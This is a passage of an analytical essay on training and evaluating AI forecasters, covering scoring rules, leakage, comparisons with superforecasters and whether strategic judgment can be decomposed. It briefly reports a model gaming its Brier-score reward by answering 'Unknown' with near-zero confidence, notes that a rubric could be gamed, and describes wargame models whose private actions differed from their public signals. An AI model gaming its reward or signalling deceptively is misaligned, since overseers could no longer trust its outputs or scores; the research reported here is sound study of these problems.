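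Some developers use the logarithmic score, y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p), where results closer to zero are better. Both this and the Brier score are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best average result by reporting the probability it believes. But the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes without limit, while the Brier score can't exceed 1. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of −4.6. Raising the forecast to 0.999 hardly changes the Brier score but takes the logarithmic score to −6.9. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 post by the forecasting company Mantic, found that the Brier score made training steadier, perhaps because of its limit.

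### Bad forecasts often win

Suppose the true chance of an event is 60 per cent. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33, which is worse. But if the event happens, the 0.9 forecast scores 0.01 and the 0.6 forecast scores 0.16, so on a single question the worse forecast gets the better score 60 per cent of the time.

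Over ten such questions, the forecaster who always answers 0.9 still finishes ahead about one time in six. Over a hundred, this happens less than one time in a thousand. Outcomes can therefore train a forecaster, but only with many questions that don't all depend on the same events.

Training also has to preserve the size of each win and loss. The 0.9 forecast scores 0.15 better when the event happens and 0.45 worse when it doesn't, and the bigger loss teaches the model caution. The standard version of group relative policy optimisation loses this information because it divides each group's advantages by their spread. Suppose the model makes two forecasts for the same event, 0.5 and 0.7, which are equally far from the true chance of 0.6. If the event happens, the 0.7 scores 0.08 better than the pair's average, and if it doesn't, the 0.7 scores 0.12 worse. Weighted by their chances, the gain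 and the loss cancel out, so training favours neither forecast. After the division, the 0.7 is either 1 better or 1 worse, and since it is better 60 per cent of the time, training favours it. In the same way, training favours 0.9 over 0.7, and so on up to 100 per cent.

This happened in one of the first experiments, reported in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). A model trained with the division put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 or above 90 per cent, many at exactly 0 or 100 per cent. One question asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and the model gave a probability of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9 per cent of forecasts were that extreme, although some answers contained gibberish. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the division can also distort forecasts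 for questions with more than two possible answers. In its experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. Developers who check only that accuracy could miss the problem.

Lee and colleagues warn that repetition also pushes forecasts to extremes, even with a sound reward. A model that practises the SpaceX question often enough learns that the answer was yes and forecasts 100 per cent. A memorised answer to a maths problem is at least correct for that problem, but the right forecast for the SpaceX question in December 2023 may have been 60 per cent. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order, because further passes caused severe overfitting. Forecasters need a larger supply of fresh questions than coding models do, because coding problems can be reused much more safely.

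The reward is also a poor measure of whether the reasoning was sound. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 live questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. The agents picked the correct outcome about as often when they made errors such as overstating evidence or changing their minds without support as when they didn't.

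### How much forecasters have improved

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that they generated automatically from news. They used the logarithmic score as the reward and tested the model on later events. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 more generated questions. A model seven times larger that did not receive this training scored 0.211 and 0.226 respectively.

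The improvement is large, but the starting point was hardly better than always answering 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. The model may also have learned mainly that most events people ask about don't happen. If a fifth of the questions in a set resolve yes, always answering 20 per cent scores 0.16. Mantic reports a similar share, 18.8 per cent, for comparable questions in one Metaculus tournament.

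Adding more questions brought only modest gains. In the 2025 experiment, training a small model on 10,000 Polymarket questions improved its score from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts for each test question improved it to 0.190, while the betting market scored 0.151 on the same questions. Mantic trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Further training did not improve it. Without the research that Mantic's system prepares for each question, training improved the model by only 3 points.

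Mantic's model received research that had already been gathered, so training couldn't improve the search for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search as well as forecast. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions and gave the agent up to ten turns to search, read pages and look up economic data from 7 to 90 days before the outcome. On 265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and beat three other commercial models by 0.019 to 0.032. It also cost about a twentieth as much to run as Opus.

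The gap of 0.002 on 265 questions is negligible, though Afifi and colleagues present it as beating the frontier, and always answering 50 per cent would have beaten every model in the test. The questions were hard because the researchers chose ones the market hadn't settled and hid the market price, but they weren't unpredictable, since the market scored 0.189. The model improved more clearly in reliability. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, fell by 31 per cent, and it answered nearly every question, up from 79 per cent.

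Ye and colleagues measured separately how much training improved a model's search for articles and its forecasts from them. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, another open model, and tested it on questions with several possible answers, using a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared error for each answer. The score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting. When the same reader used articles found by the trained model instead of those found by the original, its forecasts improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's forecasts were about 0.06 better.

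So training mainly improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities. That skill may be fairly general. *OpenForecaster*, a small model trained on questions from the news, also became better calibrated on science and factual questions unrelated to forecasting. An adviser on the licence would need the same skill to avoid sounding certain when the evidence is weak. But a well-calibrated adviser may still know very little about what a refusal would lead to.

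### Keeping the answer out

Training on resolved questions works only if the model can't see the outcome before it forecasts. Leakage, which occurs when a later fact gets into the question or the evidence, inflates test scores and can also harm training. The *OpenForecaster* project found the answer in the text of about 40 per cent of its automatically generated questions. Training on these made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to rely on hints.

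Cleaning the questions can mean discarding most of them. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote up to three questions about each of 248,321 news articles. A second model threw out those the article didn't clearly answer, chose the best of the rest, and rewrote any passage that gave the answer away. Of 744,963 candidates, 52,183 survived, or 7 per cent. A forecaster trained on questions with only the leaks removed needed about three times as much data and computing to do as well as one trained on the fully filtered set.

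Search results can also leak the outcome, even with a date limit, because publishers update old articles and later events affect which pages rank highest. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched fixed monthly snapshots of news and used only articles published at least a month before the outcome. Afifi and colleagues searched the live web, but blocked betting sites, removed text dated after the cutoff, and had a separate model judge each remaining page.

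Strict filters can leave an agent with outdated evidence. In one of Afifi and colleagues' published examples, the trained agent had to estimate, as of 11 June 2026, the probability that Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected both pages the agent tried to open, and after several turns its newest evidence was an article from August 2024. It gave a 20 per cent probability. No meeting took place, so the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04 despite relying on information nearly two years old.

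The choice of questions can also reveal the future. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects resolved questions about whether particular ministers will leave office before 2030. The only ones resolved so far are those where the minister has already left, so the model would learn to answer yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 test by using only questions that were due to close before they assembled the set. The wording of generated questions can also reveal the future. Asking who "will be confirmed" as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, an example from Chandak and colleagues, gives away that someone will be. *Future-as-Label* reduces this risk by generating questions from articles published before the forecast date.

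### Thousands of questions, few separate events

Archives can supply a huge number of questions, but many of the outcomes share the same causes. Lee and colleagues point to public databases containing nearly a billion economic time series. A developer could ask a thousand questions about whether particular companies' shares will fall next quarter, but one financial crash would determine most of the answers. If the outcomes had an average correlation of only 0.1, the average score on a thousand questions would be about as reliable as the average on ten independent ones. A model trained on questions from a boom would also learn habits that fail in a recession.

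Presidential elections come once every four years, and each differs from the last. The licence decision would be even rarer, and few of the available questions resemble it. Politics, cryptocurrency and finance make up 74 per cent of Afifi and colleagues' training questions. The *OpenForecaster* post notes that sport accounts for 81 per cent of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and warns that a model trained on those would learn rules about sport.

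Researchers have found ways to make each event more useful for training. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks by making forecasts on several dates before each outcome. With the same amount of training, this lowered the Brier score from 0.668, with a single date per event, to 0.626. Chandak and colleagues ask for a name or a place instead of a yes or no, because bad reasoning gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time. When they rewarded the model only on its Brier score, it learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on 40 per cent of questions, so they added a reward for correct answers.

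Both methods make better use of the events available, but neither makes events happen more often.

### Questions that take five years

Suppose the minister wants to know whether releasing the new model will lead to a serious misuse within five years. To train on five-year questions in 2026, a developer must either use a model whose training data ends in 2021 or write the questions now and wait until 2031. Lee and colleagues point out that older models are weaker and less informed. A 2021 model would have no information about ChatGPT, for example. Even if the developer trained a strong new model on text from before 2021, all its five-year practice questions would cover the same five years, with the same pandemic, wars and AI boom.

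The newest models have the shortest practice period, because only events between their training cutoff and today are usable. Some old questions also become useless with each new model, because its training data includes the answers.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on questions that have not yet resolved. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and updates the model as answers arrive. Waiting for answers removes most leakage, and it is practical when they take days or weeks. With a five-year question, the developer would have replaced the model many times before the answer arrived.

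The simplest alternative is to train on short questions and hope that the skill carries over to long ones. There is a little evidence that it does. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, training on several dates instead of one helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, improving the score by 0.072, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. But these questions still cover only weeks or months. Short questions also reward the expectation that little will change, which is usually right over three weeks but could be badly wrong over five years of rapid AI progress.

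Lee and colleagues suggest adding related questions that resolve sooner. For the licence, a developer could ask whether a foreign competitor will release a comparable model within six months, or whether the police will report a first attempted misuse. These outcomes would test parts of the adviser's reasoning but not how the parts combine, so an adviser could be right about every early sign and still be wrong about the epidemic.

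They also propose scoring a forecast against a later forecast. The developer would compare the model's 2026 answer about 2031 with a market's price, or the model's own answer, in 2027. This can work better than using the outcome when similar events are rare. Suppose the true chance is 60 per cent and the market's price always implies 70 per cent. The market's squared error is 0.01, while a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1, has an average squared error of 0.24. Averaging the outcomes of 24 similar, independent events reduces that error to 0.01, the same as the market's. With more events the outcomes do better, because the market's bias never averages out. Most five-year policy questions won't have 24 similar events, so the later forecast may be the best signal available. But if the later forecast relies on the same mistaken assumption, training will reinforce it.

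Developers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent without knowing the outcomes, so they can test forecasts about 2031 today. If a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance, it should give a 30 per cent chance to the event not happening, and it shouldn't rate a coup and a war together as more likely than a coup. The *OpenForecaster* post applied such checks to forecasts for 2025 to 2028. After training on short-term questions, the model's violations fell by 15 per cent on one measure and 4 per cent on another, but violations of the simplest rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent, rose by 46 and 37 per cent. Forecasts can be consistent and still wrong, so these checks can expose bad long-range forecasts but can't identify good ones.

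Lee and colleagues also suggest using events from before the model's cutoff. One version uses facts that models remember poorly, such as which of two similar products sold better. In another, a model writes false news reports, such as one saying that a successful rocket launch failed, so that remembering the real outcome doesn't help. In principle, using earlier events would provide decades of training questions, including ones that look five years ahead. But the model that writes the false reports also generates the later outcomes, so the forecaster learns that model's assumptions about how the world works. Lee and colleagues ran no training experiments on either idea.

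Chai and colleagues avoid waiting for questions to resolve by rewarding the agent's reasoning instead of the outcome. A strong model scores each stage of the agent's work against a rubric that covers its searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. If the agent invents a fact, that stage scores −1. On 126 Polymarket questions, the finished model's Brier score was 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the original. Better tools and note-taking accounted for 0.028 of the improvement, training on example runs for 0.031, and the rubric for 0.015. A second version, trained on the same rubric with a different algorithm, gained only 0.002 from it. The rubric helped more on ForecastBench, a separate set of live questions, where it improved the two versions' scores by 0.041 and 0.016.

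A model could learn to game this rubric too, but in forecasting, developers can at least check for this by comparing the rubric's scores with real outcomes on questions about next month, and they can remove criteria that don't help. For questions about 2031, they would have to assume that the same criteria still identify good reasoning.

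## Do AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters?

Training on resolved questions has made a few open models about as good at forecasting as the big commercial ones. The strongest AI forecasters usually start from the commercial models and add software that searches for evidence, queries several models and combines their answers. By December 2026, on questions that resolve within a few months, the best of these systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a proven record among the most accurate human forecasters. This is the strongest evidence against the lag argument, because AI has come close to the best humans at one part of strategic judgment while people still choose most AI experiments.

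### How ForecastBench works

The best-known claim of parity comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Each round of ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from four sites where people bet on or forecast real events, including Metaculus and Polymarket. For market questions, forecasters see the market's price or the crowd's forecast from ten days before their answers are due.

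AI systems answer new questions in every round, but the human panel answered only once. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts on 21 July 2024. Because the AIs and the superforecasters answered different questions, the institute has to correct for difficulty. It takes the forecast's Brier score on each market question and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. By August 2026, 57 of the panel's market questions had resolved. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.083 on them and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is about −0.017. An AI that scored 0.060 on later questions, where the market scored 0.077, would get the same adjusted score, so the benchmark would rate it equal to the superforecasters.

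Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically. The overall score is a plain average of the market and dataset scores, so the panel's 57 market questions count as much as its 521 dataset questions.

### The July claim

Cassi AI had the leading system in July. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

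The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four are above 0.05, the usual threshold for declaring a difference.

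A high p-value means only that the data don't show a clear difference between two forecasters, and a test with few enough questions can produce one even when one forecaster is clearly worse. The institute acknowledges that the margins of error overlap substantially, and says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

AI systems matched the panel on dataset questions in May. By July, a preliminary leaderboard covering only those questions ranked 17 submissions above the panel. The institute considers these questions the easier half for AI, because they largely require looking up data and calculating base rates. It put more weight on the market questions, which often concern one-off events, and Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on those. The lead was small, however. In August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022 and the panel's was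 −0.017, each with a margin of error of about 0.017.

### A baseline from 2024

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems that keep improving were being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts from July 2024. The panellists also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. In earlier controlled trials, teams consistently beat individuals.

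The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. The extrapolation assumes that market prices are as hard to beat now as they were then. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports a surge of AI trading on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, which may have made prices more accurate. If so, the extrapolation is unfair to the AI systems. But the market's average error on the benchmark's questions rose by more than a third between April and August 2026, so it is hard to say whether the extrapolation favours the AI systems or the superforecasters.

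Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Its tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, both teams answered the same 99 questions (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots could not see the Pros' answers. This arrangement also addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork.

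On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b ÷ p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 60 per cent, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49 per cent.

The bot team's average score ranged from −20.0 to −8.9 in the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and the Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of them. In spring 2026 the bots scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a score of −0.26 for summer 2026. In the example, that is the difference between 60 per cent and 59.8 per cent. Two equally good teams would usually differ by at least this much (p = 0.935).

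These results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench, because the comparison is live and the spring interval rules out a large human lead. Good Judgment's argument that Metaculus's Pros had won every tournament by a large margin is now out of date. Individual Pros still have a slight edge. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

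### Short questions with plenty of data

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from early 2026, describes a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Many respondents added that an early AI win wouldn't mean much, because many questions concern sport, weather or financial data, where AI benefits from quick access to information. Good Judgment added that the longer-range questions had yet to resolve.

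In July, Good Judgment extended the criticism to market questions. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both can be settled with a database, but a leader has no such database for predicting how a rival government will react to a new policy.

Metaculus's questions partly address this, because people write them and they cover elections, geopolitics and law as well as economic data. But the spring results show signs of the same skew. The bot team beat the Pros by 3.5 points on questions with a numerical answer, but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so these gaps could easily be luck. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander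 guesses that bots are very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else.

There is no comparable answer for long-range questions. The label on Cassi's entry suggests that it dates from 10 May 2026. If so, every question behind its July score had resolved within about ten weeks. The superforecasters' record includes questions that took up to two years to resolve, and 33 of the panel's 90 market questions were still missing from its score in August.

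Long horizons matter because superforecasters stand out partly for how far ahead they can predict. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this.

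### Forecasting with the market's answer in hand

Good Judgment's most serious objection concerns the market prices that forecasters see. The institute had earlier found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. A model that follows prices this closely may be adding almost nothing of its own.

Dominus worked out how well a forecaster would do by simply repeating the price. ForecastBench reports scores on an index where always answering 50 per cent earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. These are the scores on market questions as of August 2026:

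| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster panel | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models, which lack the leading systems' tools, score barely better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent when they aren't given the market price. When they are given it, they score worse than if they had copied it. Even for Cassi's system, the price could account for most of the score. Several anonymous entries in the top 30 have 40 to 70 per cent of their forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. They may not have copied it, though, because half the questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100 per cent, where any sensible forecaster would agree with the market.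 The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Dominus also tested whether any of 527 forecasters had beaten the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. About 90 could plausibly be just as good as the market, and if they were, about two of them would appear to beat it by chance. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecaster panel, but neither result is significant after a standard correction for running so many tests.

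Dominus argues that these two can fairly be judged without the correction, because others had singled them out before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters (uncorrected p = 0.017), who were the benchmark's reference point from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system (p = 0.004), because the institute singled it out for its high score, which came partly from the same questions.

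The test is also harder than Dominus's summary, that nobody demonstrably beat the price they were shown, suggests. It uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt. The institute prefers the newer price because systems with search tools can look it up. The panel and Cassi's system would both have a larger lead over the older price. So both probably add something to the market's forecast, in similar amounts, but the evidence for each is thin.

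Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 decision, putting the chance of a cut at 100 per cent while the market stayed in the low nineties. However, Good Judgment, an interested party, chose this single example, and the two forecasts differed by less than ten percentage points.

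Some AI systems have made money by disagreeing with the market, which a system that only copies market prices can't do. According to Hindustan Times, a developer at the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another startup, FutureSearch, made 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the developer's gain, although some of the many people betting will make a fortune by chance. Alexander attributes the gain to an AI's ability to search hundreds of neglected markets a week for mistakes that a person would need hours to find. The developer told Alexander the feat couldn't be repeated because the AI had already taken the easy money. These results are evidence of real forecasting skill, but the AI could choose which questions to bet on, whereas the minister has to decide about the licence.

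### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to both people and AI systems. The best AI entry came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that autumn. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. Metaculus's forecasters then gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer cup, but on 5 September an AI won for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The next cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

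The steady climb is more informative than the win, because a cup has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part in the final order. In Metaculus's spring tournament for Pros and bots, the individuals in first and tenth place were about 5 points apart, but each score had a margin of error of 6 to 8 points after 99 questions. With fifty questions, the margin would be roughly 8 to 11. If ten entrants were equally good and five of them were AIs, an AI would win half the time.

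Rankings also shifted from one cup to the next. Halfway through the summer cup, only two of the ten humans who had placed highest in spring were in the top ten again, along with two AIs, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to about 40th. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best either. The cup also rewards those who are closest to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can check the news every hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls the cup results closer to exhibition matches than stringent tests, though the writer now believes that AI is close to human performance.

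AI progress in forecasting might stop at parity with the best humans. Alexander discusses a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and good human forecasters are already near that limit. The Metaculus scores can't yet test this. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from noise (p = 0.784), which is consistent with a ceiling but also with continued improvement that one season is too short to reveal. Alexander expects the answer to be clear within two years.

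### From a forecast to advice

AI forecasters would be useful to the minister even if they only matched the best humans and never improved further. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The minister's staff could request forecasts for every stage of a licence and new ones whenever the news changed.

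But the benchmarks rarely include questions about what would follow from granting or refusing a licence. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions and asks how far this success extends. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens. Experts there told Alexander they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

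An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose regulators refuse licences mainly to the most dangerous models, and those models sometimes leak. Misuse might then be more common after refusals than after approvals, even though each refusal reduced the risk. A minister could mistake an accurate forecast of this pattern for advice to approve everything. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

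The licence decision also depends on AI progress, which has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, during 2026. Some experts don't think this is a special weakness, because advances in AI tend to come together, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake instead of many. Even so, the minister would be relying on forecasts in the field where they have been least accurate.

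*Tetlock Among the Machines* adds that a single probability is of limited use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. Somebody also has to think of the right questions.

Alexander's own reaction shows that AI forecasters could match the best humans and still be far from trusted. FutureSearch's system put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, at 1 per cent, and Preseen's put it at 2.2 per cent. Alexander, whose allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, did not lose hope, and decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. That may be right. But a minister who dislikes a forecast about the licence could say the same, and the benchmark scores, which come from short questions, would not show whether the minister was wrong.

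## Can strategic judgment be split into parts that are trained separately?

AI forecasters improved because developers could score their forecasts. If developers could divide the rest of an adviser's work into parts and score each one, they might be able to train good judgment in the same way, and premise 3 of the lag argument would be much weaker. Suppose the minister must choose between licensing the powerful new model now and waiting a year. That choice has at least seven parts.

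| Part | Example from the licence | Possible training signal | Quality of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Is the main danger misuse, theft or a foreign rival? | Expert ratings, or whether the list covered what later mattered | Poor, since hindsight covers only the path taken |
| Predicting outcomes | Will a comparable foreign model appear within the year? | Resolved questions | Good over months, weak over years |
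| Estimating effects | How much would waiting lower the risk of misuse? | Randomised trials | Good where trials exist, but they rarely do |
| Modelling rivals | How would a rival government react to a delay? | Opponents' moves in games, or governments' later actions | Plentiful in games, scarce in reality |
| Generating options | Would a staged release beat both choices? | Ratings by experts or AI models | Weak, since a rater can't see how an option would turn out |
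| Weighing values | How many delayed cures is a lower risk worth? | Stated preferences of the minister or the public | Fair for what people want, silent on whether they are right |
| Combining all this | License now or wait? | Expert ratings of the final advice | Weak, with no outcome to compare against |

Some of these parts contain smaller skills that developers can check. For example, an adviser has to read reports accurately, and developers can check a model's answers about what a report contains. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) tests models on this skill. Good writing is harder to score. *Sci2Pol* (2025) divides the job of turning a scientific paper into a policy brief into 18 tasks, some of them multiple choice, and draws on 85 briefs written by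 experts. Standard automatic scores, which measure how closely a text resembles the expert's version, did not capture the quality of the briefs, so the researchers used an AI judge as a proxy grader.

Models differ in which questions they treat as important. Tech Policy Press's *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* describes a study in which commercial models analysed 91 AI policies using the same instructions and marking criteria. The models divided their attention among the issues in clearly different ways, and the pattern held for another 883 documents. There is no answer key for how much attention each issue deserved.

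RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) tested a way to generate policy options. A language model played stakeholders who criticised a draft policy and suggested changes, kept the changes that improved overall satisfaction, and repeated the cycle. The paper reports that this produced a more detailed plan for reducing violent crime, better matched to the evidence, than simply asking for one. The researchers consider such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people. The stakeholders' opinions also came from a language model, so their satisfaction is a poor substitute for that of real police officers and residents.

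### Why waiting can look dangerous

A good forecaster may still need further training to estimate the effect of each option. Suppose it gives a minister the chance of serious misuse if the government waits to license an AI model, and the chance if it licenses the model now. Regulators tend to delay the most dangerous models, so these forecasts can make waiting look riskier even when it would reduce misuse.

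Suppose regulators have handled 200 applications and found warning signs, such as weak security at the company, in half of them. They delayed 80 of the 100 applications with warning signs and 20 of the 100 without. The table shows how many cases ended in serious misuse.

| | Delayed | Licensed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| No warning signs | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
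| All applications | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Delay lowered the risk of misuse whether or not there were warning signs. But a forecaster who knows only what the regulators decided will learn from the bottom row that misuse is 9 points more likely after a delay. If the regulators had delayed every application, 35 of the 200 (17.5 per cent) would have ended in misuse, compared with 50 (25 per cent) if they had licensed every one immediately. Delay therefore actually reduces the risk by 7.5 points.

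Further training on the same outcomes would not correct the mistake, because the mistake earns a higher reward. A forecaster who answers 25 per cent after a delay and 16 per cent after a licence has an average Brier score of 0.161. A forecaster who gives the minister the numbers that matter, 17.5 and 25 per cent, gets a worse score of 0.168.

Telling the forecaster about the warning signs solves the problem here, because the upper rows of the table are correct. But in practice, regulators also act on secret intelligence and private conversations. A forecaster who lacks this information may reasonably infer that a minister who waits has seen something worrying, and raise the forecast of misuse. The minister learns nothing from that inference, because he already knows what he has seen.

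Using a lottery to choose which applications to delay would also solve this problem, because warning signs would then be about equally common in both groups. With enough applications, the misuse rates would be close to 17.5 and 25 per cent. But regulators would need about 460 applications in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, and no government will decide on more than 900 frontier models by lottery.

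Economists often look instead for natural experiments, in which an accident of timing or geography decides who is affected by a policy, as a lottery would. *Project APE* describes an AI system that writes such studies from public data, on the grounds that most policies "are never rigorously evaluated". An AI judge compares its papers with articles from two leading economics journals. The judge can assess how convincing a paper is, but not whether its estimate is correct. Agents would get a better signal from using ordinary records to estimate effects that randomised trials have already measured, as long as they haven't seen the results. This would still give the minister little help with unusual policies. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) uses the same project to examine whether agents do better when they follow kinds of research already common in the literature. If they do, they would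 be least reliable on a new kind of licence.

### Predicting a rival

Games provide a training signal for modelling rivals, because the opponent's next move comes quickly and a computer can play any number of rounds. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, for 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn already split the decision into parts. A model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ.

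The forecasts were fairly good. On a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (full nuclear war), Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 149. The forecasts failed badly when the opponent's situation changed. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four against the other models. When a deadline made defeat final, it won six of eight. In one of these games, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2's actions had often fallen short of its threats. GPT-5.2 instead launched a large nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war.

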